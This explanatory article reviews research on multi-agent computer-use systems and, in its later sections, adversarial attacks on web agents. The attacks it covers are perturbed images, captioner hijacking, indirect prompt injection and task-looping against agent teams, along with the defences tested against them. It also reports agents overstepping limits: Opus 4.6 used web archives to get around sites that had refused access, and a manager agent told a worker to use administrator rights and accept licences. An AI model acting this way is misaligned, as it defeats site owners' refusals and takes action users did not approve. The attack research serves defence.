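With Opus as manager, the team completed more tasks on every benchmark, but it was slower on two of the four. Many Online-Mind2Web tasks have steps that must be done in order, so extra agents had little to do and the manager's calls added time. The team helped most when a task contained several independent searches. On WebTailBench's price comparisons, for example, the success rate rose from 3.7% to 33.9%.

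Revising the plan seems to matter more than having one. On a sample of 36 OSWorld tasks, a small Qwen model completed 25.0% alone and 27.8% with a fixed plan from Opus, a difference of one task. It completed 47.2% with up to five revisions and 58.3% with up to ten. In one OSWorld run, an agent tried to set a document in Times New Roman and found that the font wasn't installed. The manager then sent a second agent to install the font and apply it.

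Each revision can also start new attempts, so some of this improvement could come from trying more often. Koh and colleagues checked this by letting a single agent try each task up to eight times, stopping as soon as the benchmark's checker reported success. This gave the single agent an advantage no real user would have, but the team of agents still did better for the same number of actions, up to about 200.

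But the effect is probably smaller than it appears on these 36 tasks. A team of the larger Qwen3.6-27B agents gained 19.5 points on this sample but only 4.7 on all of OSWorld.

### Was the single agent too weak?

The most impressive result is on Odysseys, though its baseline also looks the most doubtful. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the scores Qwen's developers had published for the previous generation of models, because the developers hadn't released the details of their setup. But they say their version still did much better than other open-weight agents.

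Some outside evidence supports them on OSWorld. *SCALECUA* (2026), which presents a training method for computer-use agents, reports 41.8% for the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, close to the 43.8% in Koh's paper. But Koh's agent used a newer model with three times as many parameters, so one might have expected a wider gap.

On Odysseys the comparison is less favourable. Qwen3.6-27B completed 8.5% of tasks with up to 200 steps, while Jang and colleagues had reported 13.5% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B with 100 steps, although the two agents met almost the same share of individual requirements (42.1% and 42.6%). Missing final summaries may explain this. Jang and colleagues found that the Qwen models often stopped without writing one, so they added a final prompt asking for it. If the single agent in the later paper didn't have this prompt, it could have failed many tasks on the last requirement, whereas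 the team's manager always writes a final answer. This wouldn't explain the whole difference between the team and the single agent, since the team also met far more of the individual requirements (62.3%).

Another objection is that the manager, Opus, was a much stronger model than the Qwen agents, so the team's success may be due to Opus alone. Runs with Qwen as its own manager tested this, and the results varied by benchmark. On Odysseys, Qwen's management produced 23.5 of the 25.5 points gained, so most of the benefit came from organising the work differently. On the other three benchmarks, it produced about a third of the gain or less, with almost none on Online-Mind2Web.

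Opus 4.6 did better on Odysseys alone than as the manager of a team. Jang and colleagues measured 44.5% for Opus alone with 100 steps and 76.5% with 200, compared with 34.0% for the team. Opus alone was also faster. In the team, Opus only planned, and weaker Qwen agents did the browsing. The team's fees were lower, at about $0.90 per task for the manager compared with roughly $2.50 for 100 steps of Opus alone, but this leaves out the cost of running Qwen on two graphics processors. A team of Opus agents would be a more informative comparison, but the agents in Koh's experiments were all Qwen models with at most 35 billion parameters.

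### Repeating the whole task

A simpler way to use more computation is to run the same task several times and keep the best attempt. Koh and colleagues tried this in the tree search paper, using their value function to choose among complete runs. The success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven runs, below the 32.0% they got with even a small search.

This approach works much better when a model compares the attempts directly. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) turned each attempt into a short account of what each action changed on the screen. A model then read all the accounts together and picked an attempt. With ten attempts by GPT-5, success on OSWorld rose from 62.6% to 69.9%, and a mixture of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempts reached 72.6%, about the human level. With ten attempts by the smaller GPT-5 Mini, direct comparison gave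 60.2%, while scoring each attempt separately gave 50.4%, hardly better than a single attempt.

GPT-5's gain of 7.3 points is larger than the 4.7 points Koh's team gained on OSWorld, and it started from a much stronger agent. The method is also expensive, since it needs ten attempts at about $0.72 each. Like tree search, it is unsuitable for tasks with side effects, because ten attempts at buying a lamp could produce ten orders, even on separate virtual machines if they share a shop account. Koh's manager agent creates the same risk when it starts a second attempt at a subtask.

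The same researchers improved their earlier agent by removing the manager that set goals for a worker. This raised GPT-5's success on OSWorld from 48.8% to 57.9% and halved the time per task. They argue that current models can plan for themselves and that a manager's goals can become outdated. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, also got worse results on OSWorld when they gave small open models a separate planner, partly because the planner's output was often in the wrong format. Generating several plans at each step recovered some of the loss but required much more computation.

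These findings are compatible with Koh's. In both studies the planner directed one worker through a single sequence of steps, so it added overhead without letting any work run in parallel. OSWorld also contains mostly short tasks of this kind, and Koh's team gained little there.

### Koh's view of what agents need

Koh considers today's computer-use agents slow and brittle, and he doesn't expect stronger models alone to fix this. In the multi-agent paper, he and his co-authors argue that researchers should build and test teams of agents instead of single agents. They expect further gains from training manager and worker agents to cooperate, which they had not yet tried.

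They also describe tree search as a special case of the multi-agent method. A manager that starts several alternative subtasks, drops the poor ones and continues from the best is doing much the same as tree search, but with whole subtasks instead of single actions. The manager can copy a virtual machine to start a second attempt, whereas tree search has to reset the site and replay every action. The two methods are similar in structure, but the manager has no numerical value function and no fixed rule for choosing what to explore next, so the tree search results may not apply to it.

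So far, better models have improved reliability more than teams have. The training method in *SCALECUA* raised Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 68.7% on OSWorld without any manager, and Opus 4.6 with 200 steps completed more than twice as many Odysseys tasks as Koh's team of agents. Koh's argument for teams is stronger for speed and for tasks with many separate parts. On easy Odysseys tasks, allowing up to four agents instead of one cut the median time from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes, not counting delays from the shared model servers. In a task that required comparing several universities, Opus spent about 175 of its 200 steps on one of them and ran out before it could write the comparison.

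## How easily can an attacker hijack these agents, and what risks does Koh see?

Web agents read pages that include content from strangers, such as sellers' product photos and descriptions or users' forum posts. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one of these strangers could take control of an agent by changing a single picture or piece of text. Koh was the third of six authors. The team attacked agents on VisualWebArena's websites, including a version of Koh's tree search agent, and succeeded 67% of the time against the most vulnerable agent.

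### What the attacker can change

The user in this study is honest, and the attacker is another ordinary member of the site, such as a seller. The attacker can only add text to their own listing or alter one of their own pictures. They can't change the user's request, the agent's software, other people's listings or the site's design.

The altered pictures contain adversarial perturbations, small, deliberate changes to an input that affect what a model does. Wu and colleagues changed each colour value by at most 16 of 256 levels, which people generally don't notice. The picture filled less than 5% of the page image the agent received. The researchers consider altered pictures a more realistic threat than added text, because the change is hard to detect and a seller can plausibly deny having made it.

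The team wrote 200 attack tasks, each with a program that checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. In some, the attacker tries to make the agent get a fact wrong, such as a colour, price or seller's email address. In others, the attacker tries to make it do something the user didn't request, such as add an item to the cart or upvote a post. In one template, the attacker's goal is for the agent to offer a higher price when the user asked it to offer a lower one. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

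The agent starts each task on the page that contains the attacker's content, so the rate measures how often an attack works once the agent has reached it. It doesn't measure how often an agent would encounter one. The team also used only tasks that the best VisualWebArena agent of early 2024 could complete without interference.

### Following an attack through an agent

Many agents combine several models, and an attack has to pass from one to the next. To follow it, Wu and colleagues developed the Agent Robustness Evaluation framework, which draws an agent as a graph. Each component is a point, and an arrow joins two components when one uses the other's output. Every arrow $e$ gets a number for how much of the attack passes along it:

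$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\left[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is a message sent along the arrow, and $p_e$ describes how often each message occurs during the attack. $\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)$, the adversarial influence, is 1 if a component that followed the message perfectly would reach the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. So $\lambda$ is the share of messages that carry the attack. If $\lambda$ is lower on the arrow leaving a component than on the arrow entering it, the component has blocked part of the attack.

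Suppose a user asks for the cheapest brass lamp in a shop. The agent has a captioner, which describes each picture in words, a decision-making model, which chooses the actions, and an evaluator, which reviews the finished attempt. If the evaluator rejects the attempt, it writes advice and the agent tries once more. A seller alters the photograph of an expensive lamp so that the captioner describes it as the cheapest on the page. The lamp is invented, but the figures below are the study's results for GPT-4o, per 100 attempts:

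1. The captioner passes on the false message in 92 attempts.
2. The decision-making model also sees the page itself and often disregards the caption. It carries out the attacker's goal in 31 attempts.
3. The evaluator, working from an honest caption, accepts 18 of those 31 and rejects the rest.
4. Second attempts add another 7 successes for the attacker.

The attacker succeeds 25 times in 100, compared with 31 without an evaluator. However, the evaluator had an accurate caption only because the researchers supplied one. When it receives the false caption too, it accepts 21 of the hijacked attempts and rejects more of the attempts that weren't hijacked. In 6 cases its advice also steers the agent towards the attacker's goal. The attacker then succeeds 36 times, more often than without an evaluator.

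### Components that help and harm

The value function, which scores possible actions in tree search, had much the same effect as the evaluator. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for GPT-4o with a captioner.

| Added component | Only the decision-making model misled | Only the added component misled | Both misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | – |
| Evaluator | 25 | 8 | 36 |
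| Value function | 26 | 8 | 38 |

The last column is the most relevant to real use, since an evaluator or value function normally reads the same page as the rest of the agent. A designer would have to supply the added component with information that the attacker can't reach to get the lower figures.

Tree search has a particular weakness because it tries actions that the decision-making model rates as less likely. If one of these actions serves the attacker, the attack may cause the value function to give it a high score. Wu and colleagues conclude that more exploration gives an attacker more opportunities. Their evidence is limited. The search they tested looked one action ahead and considered three candidates, which is much smaller than the search in Koh's main experiments. The increases of five and seven percentage points amount to only 10 and 14 tasks out of 200.

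The captioner mattered much more. Captions had raised VisualWebArena's early scores, but the captioner was an open model that an attacker could download and study. Attacks through it succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-4V and 31% against GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the attacker had no access to any of the agent's models, and the rate fell to 19%. Without captions, it was 10%. Attackers who could add text to the page succeeded 40% of the time, even though every task required the agent to look at the page.

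The 10% figure may not hold for other kinds of screen. In a separate test with artificial pages, the attack's success rate rose from 13% to 55% when the altered picture took up more of the screen and no text described the original. Wu and colleagues suggest that phone apps could be more vulnerable for this reason.

### Defences tested in 2024

The simplest defence, an instruction to trust pictures over text and ignore any commands on the page, didn't help. Neither did a stricter version that told the model to stop as soon as it detected a contradiction. Having GPT-4o paraphrase untrusted text before the agent read it lowered the attack success rate only from 31% to 27.5%.

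A consistency check worked far better. The main model described each picture separately and replaced any caption that disagreed with its description, which cut the success of the captioner attack to almost zero. But this requires an extra model call for every picture, and 70% of the pages in the tests had more than ten. The check can also be attacked directly. Altered pictures misled GPT-4o's own captions in 38% of cases, which Wu and colleagues take as the upper limit on the success rate of attacks against this defence.

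Koh and his co-authors suspect that GPT-4o resisted better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to prioritize the user's instructions over text from other sources. This is a guess based on two models that differ in many other ways. They also describe the attack success rates they measured as a lower bound on the risk, since they adapted existing attacks and a determined attacker might develop better ones.

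### Do newer agents resist better?

The study's models, which also included Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, date from mid-2024 or earlier. The best agents of 2026 are much harder to hijack, but most of the evidence concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. Agents that resist those instructions may still be vulnerable to altered pictures.

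Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested this kind of attack in a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 leading models. The attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In scenarios where agents operated a screen, the rates were 1.1% and 16.2%.

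These rates aren't comparable with the 31% from 2024. The contest's total includes every failed draft by people who were still experimenting, while Wu and colleagues measured prepared attacks. But the contestants could read the agent's conversation in advance, which a real attacker usually couldn't. With repeated attempts, they found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal what had happened, so a user who read only that reply would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

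More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack, which could be due to chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. Gray Swan has continued the contest with new scenarios, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

Anthropic's results also show how much an attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. With safeguards, attackers who could try 200 times had a 57.1% chance of success. Opus 4.6 also led the Odysseys results and managed Koh's team of agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports better results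 for its successors. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Resistance varies widely between models and types of attack. In *SecureWebArena* (2025), an agent using GPT-5 fell for deceptive pop-ups in about 97% of cases. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues compromised agents built on a small open-weight model in about 92% of attempts, despite published defences. A detector they then trained on their own attack pages stopped all the original attacks, but raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless versions of the same pop-ups, too many for everyday use.

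The more recent evidence on altered pictures comes from open-weight models much less capable than frontier models. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2024 picture attack and counted it as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. The adapted attack succeeded in 9% to 16% of cases, and in at most 5.5% when the item moved or its neighbours changed. Their own attack succeeded in 85% to 96%. The older method's low rates were therefore due to a weak attack rather than safer agents.

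The new attack was less effective on models other than the one it was prepared for. It succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives, but only 5% to 24% of the time on unrelated models. This gives some protection to an agent whose model is secret or unlike any public one. Han and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, so their results don't show how a model such as Opus 5 would handle such a picture.

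### Getting around blocked and broken pages

Even without an attacker, agents can do things their users might not expect. In 23 runs of the Odysseys tests, when product pages failed to display properly, GPT-5.4 opened their underlying code and searched it for details such as stock levels and sizes. When a website refused access, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes looked up an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. In one case it recovered a class schedule this way.

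Jang and colleagues list both behaviours among the agents' "surprising capabilities", but also cite them in their ethics statement as examples of agents using browser functions in unintended ways. Reading the code of a broken page gets information that the site was already sending to the browser, whereas using an archive can get around a deliberate refusal. Jang and colleagues advise developers to follow websites' terms of service and robots.txt files, which state what automated visitors may access.

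This persistence is hard to train away because it also helps agents finish their tasks. Koh's manager agent gets much of its advantage from trying another route when the first one fails. To follow a rule against getting around obstacles, an agent would have to tell a faulty page from a site that is deliberately blocking it, and an error message may not show which it is.

### Risks and safeguards in Koh's papers

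Koh and his co-authors discuss risks mainly in the ethics and impact sections of joint papers, so these views aren't Koh's alone. The strongest wording is in the attack study, where Wu and colleagues call the vulnerability serious and say it needs urgent attention before anyone deploys such agents in the real world. The Odysseys paper warns that more capable agents could help people collect personal information automatically or carry out more sophisticated phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money.

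*Multi-Agent Computer Use*, with Koh as first author, has the most detailed list of risks. Koh and colleagues warn that someone could use many agents at once to scale up phishing, spam and manipulation. Even with a well-meaning user, an agent might invent information, change the wrong setting or destroy data. Their design raises a particular privacy concern because the manager collects screenshots and files from all the agents, which could include passwords, login cookies and private documents.

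They also expect agents to affect jobs that consist largely of repetitive computer work. They hope agents will mostly take over tedious tasks and make computers easier to use for people who struggle with complex software, but they ask developers to consider how the change could harm workers. Another concern is that agents may work less well in some languages or for some groups of users.

Koh and colleagues recommend that a person approve irreversible or high-impact actions, and that the system limit which websites, files and accounts an agent can use. They also say developers should monitor agents for abnormal behaviour, remove sensitive details from screenshots where possible and not keep the screenshots for long. They say the current system isn't meant for live accounts, and that their benchmark results are not evidence that multi-agent computer use is ready for deployment.

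One of their examples shows how hard it can be to decide what needs approval. When the manager sent a second agent to install a missing font, it told that agent to use administrator rights and accept any licence agreement that appeared. This is harmless on a test machine, but on an office computer, a user who had asked only for a different font might reasonably want to approve both steps.

### Can the manager keep the agents safe?

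Koh and colleagues think the manager is well placed to run safety checks, since all work passes through its plan. It could refuse a subtask that involves a forbidden website, ask the user before deleting a file, or stop an agent that seems to be stuck or breaking a rule. Each agent also has its own virtual machine, which limits the damage it can do to other files. The manager's safety checks are proposals for future research, and the experiments measured how well the team completed tasks, not how safely it did so.

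The proposal leaves a gap because the manager approves subtasks rather than individual clicks, and normally reviews an agent's work after the agent has finished. Even then, it receives only the two most recent screenshots from each relevant subtask. An agent told to compare lamps could place an order halfway through, before the manager reviews its work. Checks on purchases, messages and deletions would have to apply to each agent's actions as well as to the manager's plan.

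An attacker might also mislead the manager. Like the evaluator in the 2024 study, it would rely on reports and screenshots from pages that strangers can edit. That study suggests that a manager with trustworthy information would block some attacks, but a misled one could make them worse by sending new instructions to several agents. Koh and colleagues don't discuss this possibility in their section on safeguards.

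*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) provides some direct evidence that teams of agents have weaknesses of their own. It compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using the same models and tools. One attack used web content to make the agents pass a task back and forth until the job failed. It had no effect on single agents, but against teams it succeeded 80% of the time, on average, for three of the four leading models tested. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted it.

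Koh's design is probably less exposed to this attack, because its plan can't contain loops and the manager can revise it only ten times. But Malla and Siby found that resistance to their attacks depended mostly on the model. Adding warnings to the agents' instructions cut the looping attack's success rate from 100% to 8% for one model but helped the others only modestly. A developer who puts a new model into Koh's system would therefore need to repeat the security tests, even if nothing else changes.
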